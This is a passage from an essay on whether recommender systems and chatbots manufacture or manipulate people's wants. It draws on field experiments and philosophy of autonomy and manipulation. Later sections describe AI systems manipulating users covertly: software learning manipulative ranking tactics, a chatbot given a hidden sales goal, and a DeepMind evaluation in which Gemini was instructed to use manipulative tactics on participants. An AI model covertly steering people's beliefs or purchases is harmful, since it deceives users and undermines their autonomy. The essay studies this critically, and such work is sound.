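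Most of the remaining effect appears to work through beliefs. Recommending a film raised the chance that a user would open its details page from 1.2% to 5.7%. Users who had been unsure about a film became more certain, and their expectations moved closer to the site's prediction. Either learning about a film or a change in taste could make someone expect to enjoy it more. Learning fits better here, because the effect on beliefs was clearest where users had known least.

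Aridor and colleagues also found that watching a film changed what users expected of similar films, but a recommendation alone did not. If that holds elsewhere, a recommender can widen or narrow someone's interests only by getting them to try things. The change might still be large, since each film watched makes similar ones a safer choice.

MovieLens has no stock to sell and no sponsors. Schleef (2026) studied recommenders that serve interests other than the user's. He measured people's preferences in a laboratory and then had them choose with the help of personalised algorithms. When the algorithm was biased, people chose options with a lower expected value, and lower in their own earlier rankings, than when it served only the user. Inferring people's tastes from the choices they made with the biased algorithm would therefore give the wrong result, which is a problem for field studies that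 treat a change in behaviour as a change in preference.

Researchers can also measure wants beforehand on a live site. Between March 2023 and May 2024, MovieLens asked users on its homepage how they thought they would rate films they hadn't seen. GroupLens published the answers as *MovieLens belief 2024* (2024). Researchers can compare each user's expected rating with the one the user gives after watching. Commercial platforms could ask such questions as easily as they record clicks.

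### A sleep reminder that raised late-night viewing

The largest recent field experiment took place on one of China's biggest short-video platforms, which has more than 400 million daily users. In spring 2022, the platform had 28 celebrities record short videos telling viewers to go to bed. For a random tenth of users, it ranked these videos higher between 1 and 5 a.m., with at most one boosted video per user. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) analyses 200,000 people, half of them from the boosted group.

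About 18% of the boosted group saw a bedtime reminder, against 2% of the others. But the boosted group spent 14.75% more time on the app in the small hours during the campaign week, and 2.18% more time on it overall. Eight weeks after the campaign, their late-night use was still 3.6% higher. Over those eight weeks, the share of gaming videos in their feeds rose by 3.9% relative to other users' feeds, and the share of videos about books fell by 2.4%.

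The researchers argue that the campaign revealed an existing taste for celebrity content, which the recommender had shown some users too rarely to detect. To support this, they split viewing into two parts:

videos played = videos recommended × share of recommended videos that users play

Users became more willing to play almost every kind of video, with no clear shift towards topics close to celebrity. If the reminders had acted as advertising for celebrities, users should have become more willing to play celebrity videos in particular. The recommendations did shift towards those topics, which suggests that much of the change happened in the software.

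The argument has gaps. If the system had discovered a hidden taste for celebrity entertainment, that category should have gained the most, but its share of the feed rose by only 0.6% over the following eight weeks, far less than gaming's. The researchers also expected the largest effect among people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates do peak there, but the differences between groups are not statistically significant. The general rise in willingness to play videos could also mean that people had simply grown fonder of the app. The researchers acknowledge that they can't fully rule this out, but note that the same users watched no more live broadcasts, which the campaign did not cover.

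The experiment shows that a tiny, temporary change to a recommender can alter real people's behaviour for two months. Because nobody asked these users what they wanted, before or after, it can't show whether the extra hours satisfied an old want or a new one, or whether the users were glad of them.

### Feeds, attitudes and diversity

Some experiments on political feeds have measured attitudes directly and found no change. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* cites work by Guess and colleagues from 2023 that found filter bubbles, feeds that narrow what people see to what they already agree with, had no short-term effect on political attitudes. The report on the Chinese experiment cites Guess and colleagues for a large fall in use when a chronological feed replaced an algorithmic one. Together, these findings suggest that a feed can strongly affect how much time people spend on it without changing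 their opinions much, at least in the short run. However, *The Diversity Paradox revisited* also cites work by Levy from 2021 as evidence that algorithmic exposure can increase polarisation. Political opinions are also a hard test of a feed's influence, because adults have usually held them for years and share them with friends and family, while few people have a settled view on a product such as limited-edition trainers.

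*The Diversity Paradox revisited* is itself a simulation, although it starts from real records of 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 listeners on the music service Last.fm. The researchers simulated two more years of purchases and listening under eight recommenders. They varied how often users followed recommendations, from never to always, and measured how evenly each user spread their choices across items.

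At the end of the two years, the simulated Last.fm listeners who had followed recommendations more often had more varied habits. The effect was mild for Amazon customers. But individual variety fell over time at every setting, which the researchers attribute to the feedback loop between users and software. That can't be the whole cause, because variety also fell when users never followed a recommendation. The rule for independent choices may explain this, since it drew 40% of the options from what a user had already bought or played most and another 40% from what was popular with everyone. Habits would therefore narrow even without recommendations.

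Comparing settings is more informative. With three of the eight recommenders, the overlap between different Amazon customers' purchases more than doubled when customers always followed recommendations instead of never following them. Other recommenders had weaker effects, and one steered some demand towards niche products. So the choice of algorithm may matter more than whether a shop has a recommender. But these are patterns in simulated purchases, and similar purchases may reflect either shared tastes or a limited choice of products.

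### Small effects and missing data

Even if all of these results are correct, there are reasons to doubt that recommenders do much to change what people want. MovieLens users ignored about 97% of the films in the recommended group. On the Chinese platform, the increase in total use was no longer statistically significant by the seventh week after the campaign, and only the late-night effect lasted. Anchors may change little more than the answers people give. Outside experiments, selection can look much like preference shaping, because a person who is becoming more interested in trainers will both watch more videos about them and be recommended more.

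The main reply is that nobody has tested long exposure. The television experiment lasted one session, the MovieLens study six months and the follow-up in China eight weeks, while many people have used these systems daily for a decade. Adomavicius and colleagues asked how far repeated biased recommendations could shift people's preferences, which a single session could not show. Randomised trials also tend to compare people who have all lived with recommenders for years, so they miss any change that everyone has already undergone. In the China study, both groups' feeds came from software that learned from everyone's behaviour, so the researchers regard their estimates as a lower limit.

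Platforms also control the evidence, and a company that found it was changing its customers' tastes would have little reason to publish that. The Chinese company took part in the research but would not tell the researchers the size of the ranking boost, and it kept some basic statistics confidential.

This reply explains why the evidence is thin but doesn't add any. A drift too small to detect in two months could become large over ten years if it accumulates, or disappear if it fades, as total use did in China. So far the sceptic has the stronger case on short-term effects on lasting wants, and neither side has much evidence about long-term effects. Users could supply some of the missing data. The Amazon records in the 2026 simulation came from a pool of 5,027 Americans who volunteered their purchase histories, and researchers could survey such volunteers about their wants over several years.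 They would still need to randomise what those people see, and for most recommenders only the company that runs the system can easily do that.

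## What makes a want manufactured

Suppose a platform ran the decisive study and found that months of recommendations had given a casual buyer a lasting taste for model trains. Her want would be manufactured, meaning that it exists because someone who gains from it created it. That alone wouldn't make it bad. Most parents would be happy if a publisher got their teenager hooked on Jane Austen, and that would be a manufactured want too.

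A critic of the shop could say that the hobby does the buyer no good, because she was just as well off before she wanted the trains. The critic could also say that the want isn't really hers. Economists have argued mainly about whether such wants are worth satisfying, and philosophers about whether they belong to the person who has them. A want could be worth satisfying without being the person's own, or the reverse.

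### Demons and silk shirts

Economists generally accept that the more of a good people have, the less they gain from a little more of it. It seems to follow that extra production matters less as a society gets richer. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith, in *The Affluent Society* (1958), described how his colleagues avoided this conclusion. Rich people buy new kinds of goods instead of more bread, and nobody can compare a man's pleasure in fancy loafers today with his relief, years ago, at a roof that no longer leaked. Galbraith admitted that he couldn't disprove this, so he tried another argument:

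1. The case for producing more goods rests on the urgency of the wants they will satisfy.
2. That case works only if the production did not itself create the wants.
3. In a rich society, production creates many wants, passively when people see what their neighbours have bought and actively through advertising.
4. The urgency of those wants is therefore no reason to produce more.

John Kenneth Galbraith called this dependence of wants on the process that satisfies them the "dependence effect". He illustrated it with a man whom demons attack every morning, giving him a passion for silk shirts one day and orange squash the next. If the man did nothing to cause the demons, everyone should help him find shirts. But if he bred them himself, and every shirt stirs them up further, he might do better to reduce the number of demons than to get more shirts.

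Econlib's short biography of Galbraith points out that he saw an admirable case for satisfying even bizarre and frivolous wants, though many readers took the book for an attack on showy spending. He objected to praising production for meeting a need that production had caused. He concluded only that people in a society that produces more may be no better off than people in one that produces less.

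Galbraith adds that a want can't be very urgent if advertising can create it, since a hungry man doesn't need anyone to tell him about food. This argument is weaker, because someone with dangerously high blood pressure may feel fine and not want pills until a doctor explains the risk.

The second premise is the one to examine, and invented numbers help. Suppose an advertisement makes a man feel shabby in his old coat, which costs him 10 points of well-being, and a new coat restores the 10. The purchase did him 10 points of good, but the whole episode did him none, and he has paid for a coat. Now take a woman who has never heard an opera and doesn't miss it. A friend takes her along, she comes to love it, and each performance is worth 10 points to her. In general:

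net benefit = gain from satisfying the want − cost of having the want − price

Galbraith's argument works for wants like the coat, where the gain from satisfying the want roughly equals the loss from acquiring it, but not for wants like opera, where the gain is much larger. The coat and the opera ticket look equally valuable in a sales log, or in any other measure that starts when the customer already wants them.

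### Hayek's reply

The economist Friedrich Hayek answered in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (1961). He agreed that people would not want most goods if nobody produced them, but denied that this makes the wants unimportant. He thought that the only innate wants are probably food, shelter and sex, and that people learn all the others from those around them. Nobody wanted literature before there was any, so novels create the want they satisfy. If that made the want worthless, literature would be worthless too, and it would be disreputable for a school to teach children to enjoy poetry.

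This refutes the second premise as Galbraith worded it, but it doesn't deal with the case of the expensive coat. Hayek comes closest when he recalls Europeans who went short of food to keep up a respectable appearance. He says their spending was misguided, but that it doesn't show they had more income than they could use well. That is a fair answer to someone who thinks a whole society produces too much, though it does little to help the person in the coat.

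Hayek also accused Galbraith of sliding from the claim that production creates wants to the much stronger claim that producers determine what their customers want. He argued that every producer tries to do this, but each competes with all the others and with the example set by other consumers, and the buyer still chooses among the offers. He conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity if a producer could deliberately determine what people want.

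This reply works well when a single seller tries to create one want in someone who visits the model-train shop once a week, because she also sees rival shops and her friends have hobbies of their own. These protections are weaker if she spends four hours a day in one feed, where the same software may rank the rival offers and decide which of her friends' purchases she sees. Hayek thought that other people's example would soon offset the pressure even if each consumer faced only one producer, but he didn't consider a producer who could choose which examples the consumer saw.

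The evidence so far supports Hayek, since no field experiment has yet shown a recommender creating a lasting want. But "determine" sets a very high bar. The hypothetical train shop came out ahead over a year if just over 3% of its buyers became collectors. A shop that fails with 97 of every 100 customers doesn't determine anyone's wants, yet the other three have a want they otherwise wouldn't have had. Hayek's argument defends markets in general and leaves open the position of those three people.

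### The jacket and the ice cream

In the 1980s the philosophers Robert Arrington and Roger Crisp argued over whether advertising overrides people's autonomy, their capacity to govern themselves. Arrington's *Advertising and Behavior Control* (1982) starts from Hayek's point. Arrington hadn't always liked Erik Satie's music, but once he acquired the taste it was his own, and he sees no reason to treat the desire for an advertised product differently. He holds that a desire is autonomous if the person accepts it. A kleptomaniac's desire to steal is not autonomous, because he also wants to be rid of it. Arrington disowns a craving for steak sauce that a maddening television commercial gave him, but he accepts most of the other desires he has picked up from advertising. His best evidence is that he keeps buying the same products without regret.

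He also denied that advertisers control their customers. On his definition, one person controls another's action only if they intend to bring about every condition that the action still requires. An advertiser typically relies on desires the customer already has, such as a wish for youth or adventure, and merely attaches a product to them. Customers aren't necessarily irrational to buy cosmetics for a feeling of adventure, because they may really get that feeling without having an adventure.

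Crisp, in *Persuasive Advertising, Autonomy, and the Creation of Desire* (1987), disagreed on every point. He contrasted two purchases. In the first, he reads about a clothes sale, goes to the shop and buys a jacket. The advertisement helps to cause his desire, but he judges the colour, style and price for himself. In the second, a cinema in New Jersey flashes messages about ice cream too briefly for anyone to notice, and the audience buys ice cream in the interval without really having decided to.

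Crisp thought that much ordinary advertising resembles the ice cream example. An advertisement shows a man using hair dye, then sitting in a position of authority, surrounded by admirers. A customer might say he bought the dye to look younger, when in fact he bought it because he unconsciously linked it with power and sex, which he could not accept as a good reason. Crisp argued that most people strongly want not to be manipulated without their knowledge and for no good reason. They would therefore reject a desire planted in this way, even if they still felt the craving after learning where it came from. Buying the product again is not evidence that they accept the desire, since the manipulation may simply have worked.

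Crisp's best counterexample to Arrington's definition of control is an Evil Genius who puts electrodes in a man's brain and makes him dance a jig. The electrodes exploit the man's desire for power, but he believes he is dancing because he enjoys it. Arrington's definition wrongly implies that this is not control, because the Genius didn't supply the desire for power. Almost every influence uses something the person already wants, including any recommender that works from a record of past choices. Crisp proposed instead that people control others when they cause them to act for reasons the others could not accept as good.

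Crisp's ice cream story is false. Aylsworth's *Autonomy and Manipulation* (2020) notes that nobody has ever replicated the cinema experiment and that later researchers call it a hoax. The contrast still works as a thought experiment, but it isn't evidence of how often advertising bypasses people's decisions. Crisp also suggests that customers won't be disappointed when a heavily advertised product turns out worse than its rivals, because they never bought it on its merits. This assumes that advertisers have a great deal of power, and he offers no evidence that they do.

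In a Practical Ethics blog post, *A World without Advertising?* (2012), Crisp argued that autonomy has a value of its own, in reply to the objection that advertising can add to people's pleasure. A man may, for example, enjoy his after-shave more because advertisements have linked it with surfing. The 1987 paper supports Crisp's reply with an offer that he expects everyone to refuse: someone else makes all your decisions and guarantees you more of everything you value except autonomy. When a reader of the blog post asked about emotional charity appeals, Crisp answered that giving because of manipulation is worse than giving autonomously but better than not giving, so a want can be less a person's own and still be worth acting on.

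### Endorsing a desire

Arrington had borrowed his test from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Lecture notes from Pomona College explain Frankfurt's 1971 paper on free will in detail. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have a certain desire, a kind of meta-preference. Frankfurt was most interested in second-order volitions, which are desires that a particular first-order desire should move one to act. A doctor who wants to feel an addict's craving to understand patients better, but doesn't want the craving to make him take the drug, has a second-order desire but no second-order volition.

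Frankfurt describes three addicts. The first takes the drug while wishing that another desire would win, and he can truthfully say that the force moving him is not his own. The second, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has no view about which of his desires should win. The third, the willing addict, is delighted to be addicted. He takes the drug freely because he wants to be moved by his desire for it, but he would take it whatever he thought about it. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon explains that the willing addict lacks free will in Frankfurt's sense because his desire and his approval match only by coincidence.

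This view avoids Hayek's difficulty, since a taste acquired from other people can be as much one's own as any other. But it examines a person's mind only at the moment of action. *Carving a Life from Legacy* (Cyr, 2018) reports the objection that a manipulated person could have exactly the right structure of desires. The train shop could persuade a customer to want wagons while also showing her videos about how collecting makes for a rich and patient life. She would then want the wagons and approve of wanting them, and the shop would have produced both attitudes. Asking whether she approves of her approval doesn't help, because the shop could have produced that too, and the questions could go on for ever.

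Something like this may already happen on a large scale. Aylsworth describes the philosopher Richard Lippke's argument that advertising encourages people to accept a whole consumer way of life uncritically. Someone who has accepted it will approve of most individual purchases without further persuasion.

However, parents, schools and churches shape everyone's standards before advertisers do. If outside influence were enough to discredit an endorsement, no endorsement would count. Cunningham, another writer on advertising and autonomy, made a similar reply in 2003 to a different critic of consumer ideology, arguing that the critic's standard would rule out the autonomy of Catholics. Aylsworth thinks this overstates the critic's position, since a person can come to a faith autonomously or otherwise, and what matters is how they came to hold the view.

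### Asking how the desire arose

Historical accounts of autonomy make that the test. Aylsworth adopts a version that the philosopher John Christman published in 1991, with three conditions for an autonomous desire:

- The person did not resist the process that produced the desire, or would not have resisted if they had paid attention to it.
- The lack of resistance did not come from anything that inhibits self-reflection.
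- The person's reflection on the process is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

In one of Aylsworth's examples, a woman asks a hypnotist to stop her smoking and doesn't care how. The hypnotist succeeds by playing on an unconscious fear. The method bypasses her reasoning, but she accepts it, so the new desire can be her own. In another example, a man tells a news site that he wants to read a wider range of opinion, and the site gets him to do so by subtly suggesting that reading widely will make him more attractive. He might or might not accept this method on finding out, and under Christman's conditions, whether his desire is autonomous depends on whether he would. A third person buys things she doesn't need because social media sites have played on her unconscious fears. She would have resisted if she had understood what the sites were doing, so those desires are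 not autonomous.

Aylsworth believes that most manipulative advertising fails the test because few people would accept a company's profit as a good reason for altering their desires. This conclusion seems hasty, since a piano teacher also earns more as a pupil's love of the piano grows, and the pupil may know this and not mind. The profit motive is a reason to look closely at the method, but it doesn't settle whether the person would accept it.

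The historical test has a clear advantage for recommenders because it does not require an intention. Arrington's definition of control does, but a recommender can turn people into collectors without anyone at the company intending it. Christman's conditions refer only to how a want formed and what the person would think of that process, so they apply whether the company planned the process or it was a by-product of training.

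### Four wants

Suppose one woman learned to love opera from a friend, and another smokes but wishes she didn't want to. A third collects model trains and doesn't know that the shop spent weeks building up her interest. A fourth took up the same hobby in the same way, but she has found out how it began and is still glad to have it. The table gives the verdict each account seems to imply.

| Want | Dependence effect: a reason to produce more? | Endorsement: her own? | No secret manipulation: her own? | History: her own? |
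|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opera, learned from a friend | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cigarettes, for a smoker who wishes she didn't want them | No | No | No | Depends how she started |
| Model trains, origin unknown to her | No | Yes, if she approves of the hobby | No | Only if she would have accepted the shop's method |
| Model trains, origin known and hobby still endorsed | No | Yes | Doubtful | Probably |

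The dependence effect doesn't distinguish between these wants, because Galbraith counted imitation as well as advertising, so even a want that comes from a friend's enthusiasm depends on production. Comparing the burden of a want with the gain from satisfying it separates them better. Opera adds something to a life that lacked nothing before, though the want could become a burden to someone who can't afford the tickets. A cigarette largely relieves a discomfort that earlier cigarettes caused. For the trains, the balance depends on whether the collector enjoys her layout or mostly frets about the wagons she doesn't have.

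Judging a want by whether the person endorses it works well for a smoker who wishes she didn't want to smoke, but many addicts are less conflicted. The philosopher P. S. Greenspan recalls hardly any conflict about being a smoker. If approval is enough to make a want someone's own, a contented smoker's craving is as much her own as the opera lover's taste. The historical test at least takes into account how the smoking started. A fifteen-year-old might have refused the first packet if she had understood nicotine, while an adult who knowingly took the risk would find it harder to disown the resulting craving. Whether the craving counts as the smoker's own doesn't change how bad it is for her.

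The accounts disagree most about the collector who doesn't know. The historical test looks the most promising here, but its answer depends on what she considers. If she looked at any one week's page, she would see some cheap wagons and have no reason to resist. If she saw that the software chose those pages because people who see them go on to spend more than twice as much, she might well object. I think most people would agree that the second description has to be the relevant one, since the first leaves out why she saw the wagons. The answer may also depend on whether the casual buyer or the collector is judging, the ambiguity Carroll and colleagues described.

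Crisp is suspicious even of the collector who knows everything and doesn't mind. He argues that a person's lack of objection to secret manipulation may itself show how deeply others have manipulated her. This could be true of some people, but as a general rule it makes his position impossible to refute, because a buyer would confirm it whether or not she objected.

Her endorsement deserves more weight than that, but how much depends on how she reached it. Experiments can show how buyers react when they learn that someone has steered them, but an immediate reaction is poor evidence, particularly if the shop wrote the explanation. Leland Gaunt's customers stopped wanting their treasures as soon as they saw them clearly. If the collector learns what the shop did, adds up what she has spent, stays off its site for six months and then goes back to her trains, it is hard to argue that the want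 isn't hers.

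## When influence on wants is manipulation

The shop may have manipulated the collector into wanting trains even if the want is her own. When we call influence manipulative, we are criticising how it worked, and a bad method can still leave someone with a hobby she is glad to have.

Philosophers usually place manipulation between rational persuasion, which offers people reasons they can weigh, and coercion, which relies on threats. A lot of innocent behaviour also falls between the two. A man who wears a suit to a job interview tells the employer almost nothing about what he is like day to day, yet hardly anyone would call this manipulative. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026), Robert Noggle surveys attempts to separate manipulation from innocent influence and finds a counterexample to every simple definition he considers.

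### Bypassing, hiding, tricking and pressing

Manipulation is perhaps most naturally defined as influence that bypasses a person's reasoning, as the ice cream messages in Crisp's cinema story were supposed to do. This definition is too narrow or too broad, depending on what "bypass" means. If it means avoiding deliberation altogether, the definition misses most of what people call manipulation. For example, a woman whose brother makes her feel guilty until she lends him money may deliberate about it at length. If "bypass" means using anything other than reasons, the definition includes graphic anti-smoking pictures that tell smokers nothing new.

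Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. They accept that online manipulation can cost people money but think it does deeper harm to their autonomy. Similar definitions are common in research on AI. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), experts often use the word to mean influencing someone, without their full awareness or understanding, to achieve a goal. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which presents a tool for exposing manipulative tactics in language models, also emphasises covert influence.

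Defining manipulation as hidden influence fits recommender systems, but it excludes a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone, because the teenager hides neither the pressure nor the aim. Defenders of the definition can reply that a parent who gives in either had no acceptable alternative, which makes the nagging coercion, or simply acted on a bad reason. This reply keeps the definition consistent but leaves out much of what people ordinarily call manipulation.

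Other philosophers define manipulation as tricking someone into a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, an unwarranted emotion or too much attention to something irrelevant. Iago does all of this to Othello. But teenagers may be able to manipulate a friend into smoking without tricking her, because she knows they will leave her out if she refuses. The definition is also hard to apply to wants. A belief is faulty if it is false, but it isn't obvious what would make a desire for model trains faulty.

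Defining manipulation as pressure covers the smoking case. It also covers a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug, so the patient takes it to stay on good terms with him. But it doesn't cover Iago, who manipulates Othello by planting a handkerchief, without pressuring him. Most philosophers who write about pressure claim only that it is one form of manipulation.

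Defining manipulation as "trickery or pressure" covers nearly all these cases but doesn't explain what the two have in common. Noggle argues that both lead people into mistakes, trickery by giving them a faulty state of mind and pressure by getting them to act against their better judgement. Shlomo Cohen doubts that any definition will work and thinks that influences merely resemble clear cases of manipulation to varying degrees.

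Anne Barnhill would spend less time defining manipulation. In a chapter that Jongepier and Klenk summarise in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022), she suggests asking what worries people when they call an online influence manipulative, and whether such influence is a problem. This is good advice for judging a particular shop's web page, where one can ask whether the shop hid its aim or exploited a weak moment. It helps less in deciding whether anyone did wrong when nobody planned the influence.

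### Software without intentions

Suppose a company's software tests many versions of a page and keeps those that raise purchases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that the software could end up with tactics we would call manipulation if a person had chosen them.

The philosophers Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson think that predictive algorithms can manipulate people. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) summarizes their argument. In an invented example, an Instagram engineer builds an algorithm to suggest videos and advertisements that will interest users. The engineer doesn't expect it, but the algorithm ends up pairing far-right videos that call for insurrection with gun advertisements, because both sympathetic and horrified users keep watching.

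Simply removing intention from the definition would go too far. In another of their examples, a man called Daniel, three months sober, sees a stranger who looks like the ex-partner he used to drink with. He is suddenly desperate to get drunk. The stranger has set off a desire without engaging Daniel's reasoning but hasn't manipulated him. Pepp and her co-authors therefore set two conditions for manipulation:

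- The behaviour or feature tends to influence people in ways that bypass their rational decision-making.
- That tendency helps explain why the behaviour or feature is there.

The stranger's face fails the second condition, because it would look the same if Daniel didn't exist. The algorithm meets both conditions. It shows the videos partly because they get people to watch more than they would rationally have chosen to.

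The train shop is harder to judge. Training leads its algorithm to favour starter items because buyers who see them spend more later, but we can't tell from that how the items raise spending. Buyers may discover that they enjoy building a layout, which doesn't bypass their reasoning, or they may feel compelled to complete sets. The shop could test this by telling a random half of new customers why they are seeing starter items. If the extra spending disappeared in that half, it probably depended on customers not knowing the reason, though some might have stopped buying because the explanation annoyed them.

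The two conditions may still be too broad. A baby's large eyes and round cheeks probably evolved partly because they make adults protective before they reason about it, and few people would say that a newborn's face manipulates its parents. Defenders of the conditions could accept this odd result and say that "manipulation" describes a mechanism without implying blame. Pepp and her co-authors do treat blame separately, since they regard the algorithm as the manipulator but give the companies that release it the duty to take precautions.

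Noggle takes the opposing view, defining a manipulative act as one in which an agent *intentionally* influences another person's attitudes in the wrong way (Werner 2024, *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*). By that standard, neither the engineer nor the algorithm manipulated anyone, though the algorithm's influence may have been just as harmful. This fits the ordinary idea that manipulation is deliberate. People expect the weather, background music and a stranger's face to affect them without their noticing, and they resent such influence far more when somebody has arranged it.

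Much of the disagreement disappears if manipulation requires only a modest intention. Marcia Baron thinks manipulators need only aim to get others to do what they want and be reckless about how. Michael Klenk describes manipulators as not caring whether their method gives people good reasons. A company that trains software to raise purchases and never checks how it does so fits both descriptions, even if no employee has ever thought about turning customers into collectors. Researchers have published warnings about this for years, so ignorance is a weaker excuse than it used to be.

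The choice between the views matters most when a company checked carefully and still missed something. Pepp and her co-authors could say that the software manipulated the company's customers even though the company had done what it should. Noggle's original definition implies that no manipulation took place. The first answer seems better to me, because it gives the company a reason to change the software as soon as it finds out what it missed.

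Some philosophers explain manipulation without relying on the manipulator's intentions. In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk distinguishes manipulative behaviour from manipulated behaviour, which he defines as behaviour that an injustice explains in the relevant way. Technology can enable injustice, so it can leave people manipulated. On this account, manipulation depends on the customer's situation rather than the company's state of mind, but someone has to decide what counts as unjust. Another chapter that Jongepier and Klenk summarise, by Massimiliano Cappuccio, Constantine Sandis and Austin Wyatt, compares manipulation by engagement-maximising systems to collective action, which no single person's intentions explain.

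### Four questions to ask of a system

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) identifies incentive, intent, covertness and harm as four dimensions that a definition of manipulation might use, but it doesn't settle on a definition.

A system has an *incentive* to influence people if doing so would raise its reward during training, as turning buyers into collectors does for the train shop. An incentive alone doesn't amount to manipulation, because the system may never learn the rewarded behaviour. Manipulation doesn't strictly require an incentive either, since an untrained system could behave manipulatively by chance.

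*Intent*, in this technical sense, means that the system's behaviour makes sense as reasoning or planning towards an objective, which doesn't require consciousness. One possible test is to change what the system's actions achieve and see whether it adapts. If starter items no longer produced collectors, a system that had shown them for that purpose should stop showing them after retraining. This is close to the comparison Kasirzadeh and Evans use to define exploiting user tampering. Researchers have no agreed way to measure intent, which makes it a difficult basis for a definition.

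*Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. They call influence that people know about persuasion if people accept it and coercion if they don't. The coercion label is doubtful, because a shopper who notices a countdown clock, resents it and buys anyway has not been threatened. Covertness is also hard to measure, because asking people whether a system changed their behaviour can prompt them to say yes.

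*Harm* means leaving someone worse off than they would otherwise have been, so identifying it requires choosing a baseline, the same problem as in the simulations of preference shaping. Some products are meant to influence people, such as software that chooses the order of maths exercises to change what students believe. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people about their meta-preferences, such as how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and asking afterwards whether they approve of any change. A platform that profits from the time they spend on it would have a reason to ignore the answers.

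The table applies the four dimensions to three hypothetical systems.

| | Shop that ranks by predicted purchase | Long-horizon shop that creates collectors | Chatbot told to push a product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | To win the next sale; company trials may add a longer-term incentive | To change tastes, if collectors spend more | Training rewards following instructions, and the seller profits |
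| Intent | Little sign of planning beyond the next choice | Yes, if it adapts when starter items stop working | The seller intends the sale, and the chatbot works towards it |
| Covertness | Shoppers know that the page has an order, but often not why | High, because the pattern spans weeks | High unless the chatbot discloses its goal |
| Harm | Overpaying when a cheaper item is hard to find | Depends on whether the hobby is worth its cost to the buyer | Depends on the product and on what the buyer would have chosen |

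Ranking by predicted purchase isn't manipulative in itself, since any shop has to put something on the first page. It becomes manipulative if the software learns to favour listings with fake urgency or misleading pictures because they get people to buy without thinking. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about clickbait and posts that provoke anger, which can earn a recommender reward in a single step.

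The long-horizon shop is a more serious case because it has an incentive to change its customers' tastes, and they have little chance of noticing. I would call it manipulation if the starter pages work by exploiting compulsion, or if they would stop working once customers understood them. If the pages give people a fair chance to discover a pleasure, the shop is more like a friend who takes someone to the opera, although the friend is usually more open about what they are doing.

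In the chatbot's case, the intention is easy to identify. Even if everything the chatbot says is true, it can mislead through its choice of facts. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who tells a person about real, recent plane crashes to keep them from flying. A chatbot could do the same by describing real faults in a rival's kettle, and a shopper who thought it was a neutral adviser would have less reason to be on guard.

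Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested something similar at Google DeepMind in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. In nine studies, 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India considered a question about public policy, finance or health. Some talked to a version of Gemini 3 Pro that had a covert goal and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics. Others talked to a version with the covert goal but no prescribed tactics, and with instructions not to deceive people or invent misinformation. A control group read one-sided information cards instead. Afterwards, participants reported their views again and could act on them, including by committing money.

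The model could produce manipulative behaviour when told to, and it could change people's beliefs and behaviour. But using manipulative tactics more often did not consistently make it more successful. Counting manipulative phrases in a chatbot's replies would therefore be a poor way for a company to measure the chatbot's influence. The measure of success also included ordinary persuasion, so it doesn't show how much of the influence was manipulation.

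### Harm to one person and power over millions

A manipulated buyer may lose money on something she didn't need. Akbulut and colleagues call this outcome harm. They distinguish it from process harm, which manipulation causes by undermining people's ability to reason, even when they end up no worse off. On this view, the shop owes even the happy collector at least an explanation.

Sarah Buss doubts the link between manipulation and autonomy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argues that manipulated people still make their own choices, and that autonomous people wouldn't reject all manipulation, since courtship involves a good deal of it. But people generally know that courtship involves some performance, and both sides can take part. The train shop's customer doesn't know that any performance is going on, and she has no comparable way to influence the shop.

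Some political philosophers ask more broadly what, if anything, is wrong with automated influence, the use of software to gather data about people and target them to change their behaviour. They find any one person's complaint surprisingly weak, because each attempt has only a small chance of working, the stakes are often no higher than which brand of kettle someone buys, and ordinary advertising exploits people's biases too. The stronger complaint is about the power that automated influence gives to the companies that run it.

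Suppose a change in ranking raises the chance that a shopper buys a certain kettle from 2% to 2.2%. The change affects one shopper in 500, who may be happy with the kettle. But on a platform with 50 million shoppers, it shifts 100,000 sales, and the platform can decide which manufacturer gets them. A shift of the same size could decide a close election. Individuals get little protection from guarding their own data, because the software can learn from other people's data and still make good guesses about them.

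A supermarket chain also changes what people buy by rearranging its shelves, and it may never abuse that power. It differs from an online platform partly because anyone can walk in and look at the shelves, while each online shopper sees a different page and usually only the platform can measure the effects of those differences. This argument depends only on recommenders affecting what people choose now, as they did on MovieLens, and not on their creating lasting wants, for which the evidence is thin.

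Concern about power also makes some remedies less attractive. If the law made platforms responsible for protecting users from every manipulative seller, the platforms would need still more control over what users see. They might use it well, but users would depend even more on companies they can't easily inspect.

The argument that individuals have little to complain about assumes that the effects are spread thinly, but they may fall mostly on a few people. Suppose the train shop shows starter items to 10,000 casual buyers and turns 4% of them into collectors. After a year, average spending has risen by less than £3 a head, because everyone spent less during the starter weeks. But the 400 collectors have each spent £285 more than they otherwise would have, which would hardly show in an audit of average spending.

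## Why an offer fitted to one person is hard to resist

The train shop that turned 400 of its 10,000 casual buyers into collectors gained only £27,600 that year, because it showed cheap wagons to everyone. If it had known in advance which buyers would become collectors, it could have shown the wagons only to those 400 and gained £114,000.

A personalised lure is an offer that a seller chooses, words or times for one person using a model of that person. Leland Gaunt, the shopkeeper in Stephen King's novel *Needful Things*, had one for everybody in the town of Castle Rock. Software can try to guess what someone is like, pick the right moment, show a cue that makes the person want the thing more, or talk to them. The evidence is much better for some of these methods than for others.

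### Guessing what someone is like

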